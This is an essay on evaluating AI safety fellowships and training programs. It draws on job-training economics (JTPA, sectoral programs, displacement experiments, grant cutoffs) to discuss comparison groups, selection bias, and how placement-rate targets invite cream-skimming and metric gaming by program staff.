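An AI safety program could match fellows with rejected applicants who have similar degrees and work experience. It could then run a placebo test with little extra work, by comparing how many safety papers each group had published before applying. If the fellows had published more, the matching hasn't made the two groups alike. Passing the test would be only weak reassurance, though, because LaLonde's group of 118 women passed a similar one.

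Rejected applicants should at least be a better comparison group than strangers from a survey. *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs* (Smith, 1996) used an intermediate group, people who were eligible for job training and lived in the same areas as the trainees but had not joined the program. This group generally gave better estimates than a national sample, but they still differed substantially from the experiment's results.

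Funders still base decisions on comparisons between participants and similar people who never applied. upReach is a British charity that coaches undergraduates from poorer families and introduces them to employers. NatCen's *Impact evaluation of the upReach programme* compared participants with graduates who had similar grades, backgrounds, subjects and universities. About 15 months after graduation, roughly 37% of participants had highly skilled full-time jobs, compared with 25% of the comparison group. NatCen cautions that it could not account for motivation or career aspirations.

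Differences in ambition could matter a lot, because signing up for years of career coaching is a sign of ambition. Suppose 45% of ambitious students and 15% of the rest get highly skilled jobs, with or without upReach. If 73% of participants but 33% of the comparison group were ambitious, the whole 12-point gap would come from selection. That is a large imbalance between students with similar grades at similar universities, so upReach probably helped, but perhaps by much less than 12 points.

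The publicity was less cautious than NatCen, which had written only that participation was associated with better outcomes. The Hg Foundation's *Graduates from low-income backgrounds 62% more likely to earn above UK median* quotes upReach's chief executive as saying that the approach "delivers real, lasting results". The foundation had paid for the evaluation and already funded upReach, and it committed another £1 million because of the findings. The evaluation was still unusually thorough compared with what AI safety programs publish.

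### Careers that were about to change anyway

An evaluator can compare participants' outcomes before and after a program instead of using a comparison group. In job training, this tends to overstate the program's effect, because people often enroll just after losing a job or some of their hours. Economists call the drop in earnings before enrollment Ashenfelter's dip.

The best evidence on what happens after the dip comes from the national study of the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), then the main US federal training program. *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, 1997) describes the study as an experiment with 21,000 people in 16 areas. This is the same experiment in which trainees' own opinions were a poor guide to the program's effect. Congressional auditors used Social Security records to follow 13,699 of these people for five years (GAO,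 *Job Training Partnership Act*, 1996). The table gives average annual earnings for the adults.

| Group | Year before | Year of assignment | One year after | Five years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men offered training | $5,106 | $4,439 | $6,901 | $8,651 |
| Men in control group | $5,246 | $4,242 | $6,410 | $8,326 |
| Women offered training | $3,230 | $2,823 | $4,702 | $6,556 |
| Women in control group | $3,048 | $2,703 | $4,323 | $6,154 |

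Men who were offered training earned $2,462 more in the year after assignment than in the year of assignment. The control group's earnings rose almost as much, and the gap between the two groups was only $491, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the offer look five times as effective as it was. Smith points out that the size of the error depends on which "before" and "after" the evaluator picks. Starting from the year before assignment would still have exaggerated the effect more than threefold.

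Using the same data, Heckman and Smith (1999) found in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* that changes in whether people were working or looking for work drove participation more than changes in their earnings did. They suggest that people often use training programs as a form of job search.

Something similar is probably true of AI safety fellowships, even though their applicants aren't usually poor. Applicants may be about to finish a degree, or may have already decided to leave a software job. Their careers were about to change anyway, and their interest in AI safety may well have led them into the field without the program. BlueDot's count for its 2022 course is a before-and-after comparison, so it could include such changes. Rejected applicants from the same round were also likely to change careers soon, which is a good reason to compare participants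 with them rather than with people who have similar backgrounds but never applied.

### When an effect seems to disappear

GAO found that JTPA had no statistically significant effect on earnings in the fifth year, although adults offered training had earned significantly more in several earlier years. For women, the benefit had not obviously faded. Women offered training earned $379 more than those who were not in the first year and $402 more in the fifth, but individual earnings varied more by then, so the larger estimate was less certain. The Department of Labor, which ran the program, made this objection at the time.

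The gains were modest either way, at about $2,500 over five years for both men and women, while the training cost about $2,400 per participant. But about a third of the adults in the treatment group never enrolled, and some of the control group found training elsewhere, so the effect on those who took part was probably larger.

The results for young men show the risk of basing a decision on an early measurement. Heckman and Smith, in *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates*, report that the experiment found a significant loss of earnings for this group over the first 18 months. Congress responded with large cuts to JTPA's youth program, although the study had covered only 16 of more than 600 training centers. By the fifth year, in GAO's data, the young men who were offered training were earning $776 a year more than the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but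 it does not suggest lasting harm.

A fellowship that checks on its alumni only once, at 18 months, could be misled in the same way. Waiting five years could be too late, because the alumni's work may no longer be useful by then. Checking at several dates would be better.

### Screened applicants can still gain

Selecting strong applicants makes a program's placement rate hard to interpret, but the program may still have an effect. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four experiments covering eight programs and 6,465 people. These programs train low-wage workers for better-paid jobs in a particular industry, such as information technology or health care. The programs screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, then randomly offered places to some of those who passed.

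In three of the experiments, people offered places earned 14%, 29% and 39% more than the control groups in the second year after assignment. The fourth program, Project Quest, supported people through one to three years of college, so its participants earned slightly less than the control group at first. Eleven years after assignment, they were earning 15% more. Job training programs rarely produce gains this large and long-lasting.

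One of the experiments, WorkAdvance, also provides something close to a placement rate with a true comparison group. Two years after assignment, about 45% of the people offered a place held their current or most recent job in the targeted industry, compared with 21% of the control group. An organization could truthfully advertise the 45%, but the program caused only a little over half of it.

Placing more people in an industry didn't always raise their earnings. At Per Scholas, which teaches information technology in New York, the offer of a place raised the share working in the industry by 42 percentage points and earnings by 31%. St. Nick's Alliance, which trained people for work such as pest control, raised the share in its industry by 11 percentage points but had essentially no effect on earnings. Katz and colleagues suggest this was partly because those jobs paid no better than the ones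 people would have found elsewhere. An AI safety program could likewise move people into jobs that count as AI safety without increasing the useful work they do.

The four WorkAdvance providers followed a common model but got different results, so one program's results may not apply to a similar program. A good trial of MATS, for example, wouldn't show that a newer fellowship with a similar schedule works.

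The reasons these programs succeeded may not apply to many fellows. Most participants had no college degree, and employers in well-paid industries often wouldn't consider them. The programs taught them skills that employers could verify, and then vouched for them. An Oxford undergraduate who has already done safety research needs this less. An experienced engineer unknown to safety organizations may have more in common with those participants.

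These evaluators could also use earnings as a convenient measure of success. Per Scholas cost $4,459 more per person than the services the control group used, and it raised earnings by $28,661 over five years, so Katz and colleagues could judge it a good investment. Pay is close to useless as a measure of success in AI safety, because an alum who left a safety nonprofit to build more powerful AI at twice the salary would count as a success by that measure.

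MATS would also face the problem of control group members later joining the program. This happened in a smaller, early trial of Year Up, which trains young adults for office and technology jobs. The trial let the 41 people in its control group reapply after ten months, and about 30% of them took part in the program during the second and third years. The measured gain in earnings fell from 64% in the second year to 34% in the third and 12% in the fourth. Nobody can tell how much of that fall came from the program's effect wearing off and how much from the control group catching up by attending it.

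### The next best university

The effect of getting into a program depends on where the person would have gone otherwise. Katz and colleagues cite studies that used admission cutoffs and found high returns to getting into a four-year public university in the United States. An applicant who narrowly misses such a cutoff may end up at a community college.

Someone who applies to a top university can usually attend another very good one. In *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (2002), Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger studied people who had entered 30 American colleges in 1976. After the usual adjustments for grades and family background, each additional 100 points in a college's average admission-test score was associated with about 8% higher earnings. They then compared students who had been accepted by similar colleges and rejected by similar colleges. Among these students,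 the earnings advantage of attending a more selective college was close to zero, though students from poorer families still seemed to gain.

Comparing students who were admitted to the same universities but attended different ones is useful because it draws on the judgment of admissions staff, who have read essays and references that an evaluator never sees. AI safety programs could do the same if they pooled their data. Two people who had offers from both MATS and another fellowship but chose differently are probably more alike than a fellow and a rejected applicant with matching CVs. Their reasons for choosing differently could still bias the comparison, and there may be too few of them in any year for it to be reliable.

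MATS applicants today look more like applicants to a top university than like people who would otherwise get no training, since some of them could join another fellowship.

A small average effect can also hide large effects on rare outcomes. For *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (2023), Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman studied 12 elite private colleges. Using internal admissions records from several of them, they compared waitlisted applicants who got in with those who didn't. Attending one of these colleges instead of a leading public university had little effect on average earnings, but it raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by about half and roughly tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm.

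This matters for people who think a few alumni do most of the good. A fellowship might hardly change how many fellows enter AI safety but double the share who lead a research team or found an important organization. Detecting that would take a far larger study. If the share rose from 2% to 4%, a lottery would need about 1,100 people in each group, roughly twice as many as MATS has trained.

It is also unclear why the elite colleges had this effect. They may teach their students more, introduce them to influential people, or look good on a résumé. If the effect came mainly from the résumé, some of the students probably took positions that would otherwise have gone to equally able people from other universities.

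### Research grants and the effect of losing

Like fellowships, early-career research grants pay promising people to do research and turn many similar people away. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* and a companion paper on training grants, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) studied applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For postdoctoral training grants, they compared people who applied between 1980 and 2000 and scored near the funding cutoff. A grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20%. The gain is worthwhile, but most of the winners' research would have happened without the grant.

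Winning a grant can affect a person's career much more than their output. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, compared applicants who narrowly won an early-career grant in the Netherlands with those who narrowly missed it. Over the following eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding, a difference of about €180,000, partly because those who missed out applied for fewer grants afterward.

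AI safety has few funders, and they read the same résumés, so one early success could bring an alum a series of later ones. If fellows were compared with applicants who narrowly missed selection, all of these would count as effects of the fellowship. But if the field's total budget is fixed, a grant that goes to an alum because of an earlier success isn't available to somebody else, so the field gains only if the alum does more good with the money than the other person would have.

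Rejection doesn't always hold applicants back. *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (2019), by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, compared junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a major NIH grant. Those who missed were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but those who remained later wrote highly cited papers at a higher rate than the winners.

The near misses may have done better because the weaker scientists among them gave up, which would raise the average among those left. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this by removing enough of the least successful winners to match the extra departures, and the near misses still did better. So failure may have led some people to improve. An evaluator of a fellowship should still count the people who left. If rejection drives ten people out of AI safety and the remaining ones write better papers,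 comparing only the papers would make rejection look good for the field.

Experiments and selection cutoffs can also show which part of a program matters. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018), Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee used selection cutoffs to study Start-Up Chile, which gives new companies cash and shared office space and also offers some of them training and mentoring. They found no evidence that the cash and office space alone improved the companies' performance. Companies that also got the training did better, for example in raising money.

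MATS and similar fellowships combine a stipend, a mentor, an office and a group of peers, and nobody knows how much each contributes. A fellowship could learn more about this by offering mentoring alone to some applicants it narrowly rejected and money alone to others. The Chilean result suggests that mentoring would help more than money, but it is weak evidence for fellowships because a start-up can look for other investors, while a student may have no other way to pay the rent.

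### Gains at other people's expense

With any of these designs, an evaluator can mistake a job that moved from one person to another for a benefit. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment designed to detect this, which studied job-search help for educated young people in 235 local labor markets in France. The researchers randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers in each market to offer the help (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), and then randomly chose which individuals to offer it to.

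The first step made it possible to compare people who got no help in towns where many others did with people in towns where nobody did. After eight months, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job, but the gain had vanished after twelve months, according to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Asistencia e Inserción Laboral para Jóvenes en Francia*. Some of the gain seems to have come from displacing other job seekers, who did worse where the program operated.

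For example, suppose 30% of job seekers in a town would find a stable job if nobody got help. Now suppose half of them get help, and 31% of that half find a stable job, compared with 28.5% of the others. An ordinary experiment in that town would show a gain of 2.5 points, even though the overall rate fell from 30% to 29.75%. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the real program had very little net benefit.

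Displacement was worse in weak labor markets and in places where the job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. Junior research jobs in AI safety seem to fit that description, since thousands of well-educated people are training for them and a shortage of supervisors limits how many people organizations can hire. Operations jobs that stay open for months don't fit it. Katz and colleagues argue that the industry training programs probably caused less displacement because they prepared people for jobs in high demand, but have no direct evidence for this.

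A small field makes the problem worse in one respect. When a training program fills jobs in a large city, the people who lose out are mostly outside the study. In AI safety, they may be the near misses in the comparison group. Suppose 50 of 100 fellows and 50 of 100 near misses would have found safety jobs without the fellowship. If the fellowship causes seven jobs to go to fellows instead of near misses, the totals become 57 and 43. The study would report an effect of 14 percentage points, although the number of people in the field hasn't changed.

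Displacement will shrink over time if the field grows rapidly, either because funders respond to a supply of good candidates by paying for more jobs or because some alumni start organizations that hire the runners-up. But someone who loses out while jobs are scarce may leave the field before then. A French graduate who missed one job could apply to many other employers, whereas a would-be safety researcher may run out of employers and go back to ordinary software work.

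The French experiment compared 235 separate labor markets. Nobody can repeat it for AI safety research, because employers in London and San Francisco recruit from much the same worldwide pool of people. Evaluators will have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead, and accept the bias in their answers.

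## How targets change the programs

A placement rate can mislead funders even if nobody tries to raise it. Once grants depend on it, staff also have a reason to raise it, and they can often do that more easily by admitting different people than by improving the training.

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people a year. Some are insiders, already on their way into AI safety. Of these, 85% would enter the field without the fellowship and 90% with it. The rest are newcomers, of whom 15% would enter without it and 40% with it. After the first year the funder asks for a higher placement rate, so staff admit more insiders.

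| | Insiders | Newcomers | Placement rate | Rate without the fellowship | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 60 | 60% | 43% | 17 points |
| Third year | 90 | 10 | 85% | 78% | 7 points |

The fellowship can truthfully report that its placement rate has risen from 60% to 85%, but with the same training, it now brings seven people a year into the field instead of 17. The staff may not notice that they are favoring insiders, whose applications tend to look better anyway.

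### Performance targets in US job training

The best-documented case of targets changing a training program is JTPA, the federal job-training program. The Department of Labor set each training center targets for how many trainees had jobs, and at what wages, when they left or 13 weeks later. A center that met its targets could add as much as 20% to 30% to its regular budget. The targets allowed for local conditions and some trainee characteristics, but a center could still gain by enrolling people who would have found work anyway.

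In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) used the JTPA experiment to study how much harm centers could do by picking the most employable applicants. They compared trainees and controls at the same rank in earnings. Women in the lowest fifth earned nothing with or without training. From there up to the top tenth, training raised earnings by a roughly constant amount. If most people gain about the same amount, a center that picks the most employable reduces the total gain only slightly, though it may be unfair to those it turns away.

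This finding is less reassuring for AI safety programs that try to bring new people into the field. Someone with a 95% chance of entering anyway can gain at most five percentage points, so the effect on entry can't be the same for everyone. The finding may apply better to skills or speed, where even a strong applicant can improve.

It is also unclear how much cream-skimming the targets caused. A Tennessee study cited by Heckman and colleagues predicted that the placement rate would have been 61.6% instead of 70.7% if eligible people had enrolled at random, but some of that gap reflects who chose to apply. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favored applicants with poor prospects, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest. In *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) call fears of cream-skimming "overstated" and attribute most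 of the differences in who took part to people's own choices and whether they had heard of the program.

The larger problem was that the targets rewarded the wrong results. Heckman and colleagues divided the adults in the experiment into 43 overlapping groups, by characteristics such as age, schooling and training center. They checked whether groups with better short-term results had also gained more from the training over 18 and 30 months. The relationships were weak and often negative. In one comparison, wages at the end of training accounted for only about 3% of the variation in earnings gains. Measuring results 13 weeks later usually weakened the relationship further.

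Estimates for such small groups are noisy, which would make any relationship look weaker. But the findings of five other job training studies ranged from mixed to strongly negative. One possible reason is that good training encourages some people to get more education, which lowers their earnings at first. A safety fellowship could have the same problem if it counted only jobs and its best alumni did PhDs.

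### Choosing when to report results

Training centers also found ways to make their results look better. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) says this began before JTPA, when a trainee's result counted only once the center officially closed the case. Some centers kept cases open for two or three years after last seeing the trainee. Under JTPA, the Department of Labor therefore required centers to close a case within 90 days of the last training.

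Centers then typically closed the cases of people with jobs right away and waited up to 90 days for the others to find one. Their employment rates would have been 20 percent lower on average if they had reported results on the day training ended. At the end of the financial year, centers that were well above their target, or had no chance of meeting it, tended to close their remaining unsuccessful cases so that these wouldn't count against the following year. Centers only just above their target had a reason to hold such cases back.

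The centers that used these tactics most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke interpret this as a sign that monitoring the caseload took resources away from training.

In 1990 the department switched to measuring results three months after a case closed. Nine of the 11 centers that answered a survey said they had begun keeping in touch with former trainees or their employers during those months. Some offered help with childcare, transportation or clothing. One center called people in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 and offered more help to anyone out of work. None of the centers reported contact after the three months.

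A fellowship that published its placement rate at six months could do something similar by giving unplaced alumni a short contract that lasted until the seventh month. There is no public evidence that any AI safety program has done this. But one reader of Thomas-Walters's audit, who thought the programs obviously worked, proposed a system much like JTPA's, in which they would choose a short-term measure and hire a talented manager with incentives to improve it. This would be quick and cheap, but the manager would have the same reasons as JTPA's training centers to improve the measure without improving the program.

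Testing a measure before making it a target doesn't ensure that it will stay accurate. Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, report evidence that a measure can become less closely related to an organization's real goal once awards depend on it. For example, BlueDot might find that students who complete good projects are more likely to enter AI safety. If funders then rewarded BlueDot for good projects, facilitators could help students polish them, and a good project would be weaker evidence that a student will enter the field.

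### What has happened in AI safety

No public evidence shows an AI safety program admitting insiders in order to raise its placement rate. Some programs favor committed applicants for other reasons, which also raises the rate. MATS said in 2023 that it would keep selecting people motivated by reducing catastrophic risks even as it advertised more widely. It feared that others would use the training to advance AI capabilities or take a place from someone more committed.

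Fiercer competition may favor applicants with publications, test scores, and other records that reviewers can check quickly. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Among those admitted, scores on its coding test had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings, which suggests that a convenient measure isn't always useful. However, applicants with publications may be better researchers, so a preference for them doesn't prove that selection is distorted.

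One critic of MATS argued that well-paid research jobs at AI companies were attracting a different kind of applicant, and said that half of recent fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. A MATS representative rejected this, saying fellows' technical ability had consistently risen and citing mentors' ratings among other measures. However, the average rating dipped slightly between the seventh and eighth programs. The representative agreed that more mentors now cared mainly about how well fellows carry out research, but considered this a good thing. A short written test on AI risk, given to each new cohort, would settle the factual part of the dispute.

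Christopher Clay, who compiled the dataset of fellowship alumni, argues that the whole pipeline favors researchers. In 2025 he knew of over 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who didn't want to do research. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. He thinks the pipeline filters out people who would make excellent managers, advocates or policy staff because they aren't exceptional researchers. Those who get in as researchers have an advantage when they apply for other jobs, because employers see the fellowship as a sign of commitment.

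The shortage of such fellowships was real, and Żurek's review also found that organizations struggle to hire operations staff and field-builders. Clay's explanation is more speculative. One experienced manager replied that they would rather hire a former researcher to manage researchers, because they could teach a researcher to manage but couldn't teach a business school graduate enough technical judgment. Another reader suggested that employers avoid operations trainees because bad operations work can damage an organization, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Research fellowships may also have won funding partly because papers are easy to count, but nobody seems to have tested this.

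The gap may be narrowing. ML4Good created a non-technical version of its bootcamp because it agreed with Clay's criticism. A rough, AI-assisted list in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* has five policy programs and seven technical ones at its most competitive level.

There is some firsthand evidence of pressure to produce papers quickly. One MATS mentor said that fellows' careers benefit most from work that outsiders can easily judge, even when their mentors want them to spend the time thinking. The mentor thought most of the projects at a recent poster session were fairly shallow. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking, which produced only some blog posts, and believed it had helped later. For one cohort, the mentor therefore chose people who seemed happy to do the same.

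MATS has also tried many times to run workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, but fellows were less interested in them than in its talks. One reader guessed that this was because fellows compete for funding to stay on. But a program of about three months would favor short projects even if nobody counted papers.

Placement rates also leave out any harm done by alumni who go into capabilities work. An alum who helps build more powerful AI lowers the rate by the same amount as one who becomes a schoolteacher. MATS once estimated that adding one typical fellow to safety work would offset adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers. By that estimate, a program that added 15 people to safety and ten to capabilities would do as much good as one that added 13 or 14 to safety alone. If each capabilities researcher instead canceled out one safety researcher, the program would do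 only as much good as one that added five people to safety, but its placement rate would be the same.

### When it makes sense to choose the strongest

Kidd says MATS deliberately picks strong applicants because its main goal is to speed people up, and because good mentors are scarcer than good fellows and want to work only with the best fellows. He would not consider this preference a distortion.

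Whether this justifies admitting more insiders depends on how much time the program saves them. In the hypothetical fellowship, suppose everyone who enters because of the program does five years of useful work, and everyone who would have entered anyway starts $a$ years sooner. The first-year cohort adds $17\times5+43a$ years of work, and the third-year cohort adds $7\times5+78a$. The third-year total is larger only if $a$ is more than about 17 months, which is a lot for a ten-week program to save.

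But if people have only two useful years left, the threshold falls to about seven months. With five years left, it would fall to about six months if insiders' work were worth twice as much as newcomers'. Kidd's argument is therefore strongest for someone who expects fast AI progress or thinks the best applicants are far better than the rest.

Programs also screen candidates for employers. Thomas-Walters suggested measuring this benefit by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. Employers learn little when a fellowship admits someone they already know, and more when it finds a talented applicant with a short track record. A program trying to maximize its placement rate has an incentive to reject such applicants.

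### Remedies and their costs

Programs could report several measures at once, but this would help only if changes that improved one measure made another worse. Under JTPA, centers were also judged on their cost per trainee who got a job, which they could improve in the same ways as the employment rate. The Department of Labor dropped this measure in 1990 because it discouraged longer training.

The share of participants who were new to AI safety would be a better measure to pair with the placement rate. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008) found that when JTPA's rewards favored a particular group more strongly, centers enrolled more of its members, including some with weaker prospects. But a fellowship that had to admit more newcomers might turn away some very good applicants already in the field, and funders would have to decide how much to give up on one measure to gain on the other.

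Fixing outcomes in advance stops a program from choosing the most flattering definition afterward, but staff then know exactly when participants need to be in a job. Courty and Marschke suggest measuring results on a random date within a fixed period. An AI safety program could have an outsider draw a date between 12 and 24 months after the program ends and look up every participant's job on that day. This would cost almost nothing, though funders might have to wait longer for results. A program should also be able to change a bad target openly, as 80,000 Hours did when it abandoned its growth target in 2017.

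Adjusting for applicants' starting points deals with cream-skimming more directly. With this adjustment, an evaluator of the hypothetical fellowship would see its effect fall, but would have to use rejected applicants to estimate how many insiders and newcomers would enter the field anyway. Staff could still favor people with advantages that the adjustment misses. JTPA's adjustment left out trainees' work histories, partly because collecting them would have cost more.

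Impact Academy's staff set fellows' starting values, so they could raise their score by rating new fellows too low. In *Description of primary metric*, Schmidt warns colleagues not to "Goodhart" the score by pursuing a higher number at the expense of what it is meant to measure.

Outside auditors could check a program's figures with fairly little work. If looking up one alum took 15 minutes, checking a random sample of 100 would take 25 hours and give a placement rate with a margin of error of about eight points. But the auditors would find nothing wrong with the hypothetical fellowship, because its figures are all accurate. Measuring a program's effects takes far more time and money. The JTPA experiment took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million.

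Funders could also require all programs to report in the same way. Coefficient Giving said it was considering shared standards as part of its work on career organizations, whose grant applications it had reviewed. It expected most of those grants to produce about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar, but called the estimates early and uncertain. If the estimates relied on applicants' own counts, differences in how applicants counted could have affected which ones looked best.

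The standards may never appear. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had already said it was considering such a project after an earlier round of grants to organizations that encourage charitable giving. If they do appear, the standards might not cover AI safety fellowships, since the funder's call for proposals named High Impact Professionals and Probably Good as examples of existing grantees.

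Under a short but useful standard, each program could report how many people it admitted, how many of them already worked in AI safety or had a job offer there, how many it later traced, and what they were doing on a set date, including capabilities work. Programs would need a few days to compile this, and small ones might need help. If Coefficient Giving then tied grants to the placement rate alone, programs would again have an incentive to admit people who already had AI safety jobs or offers.
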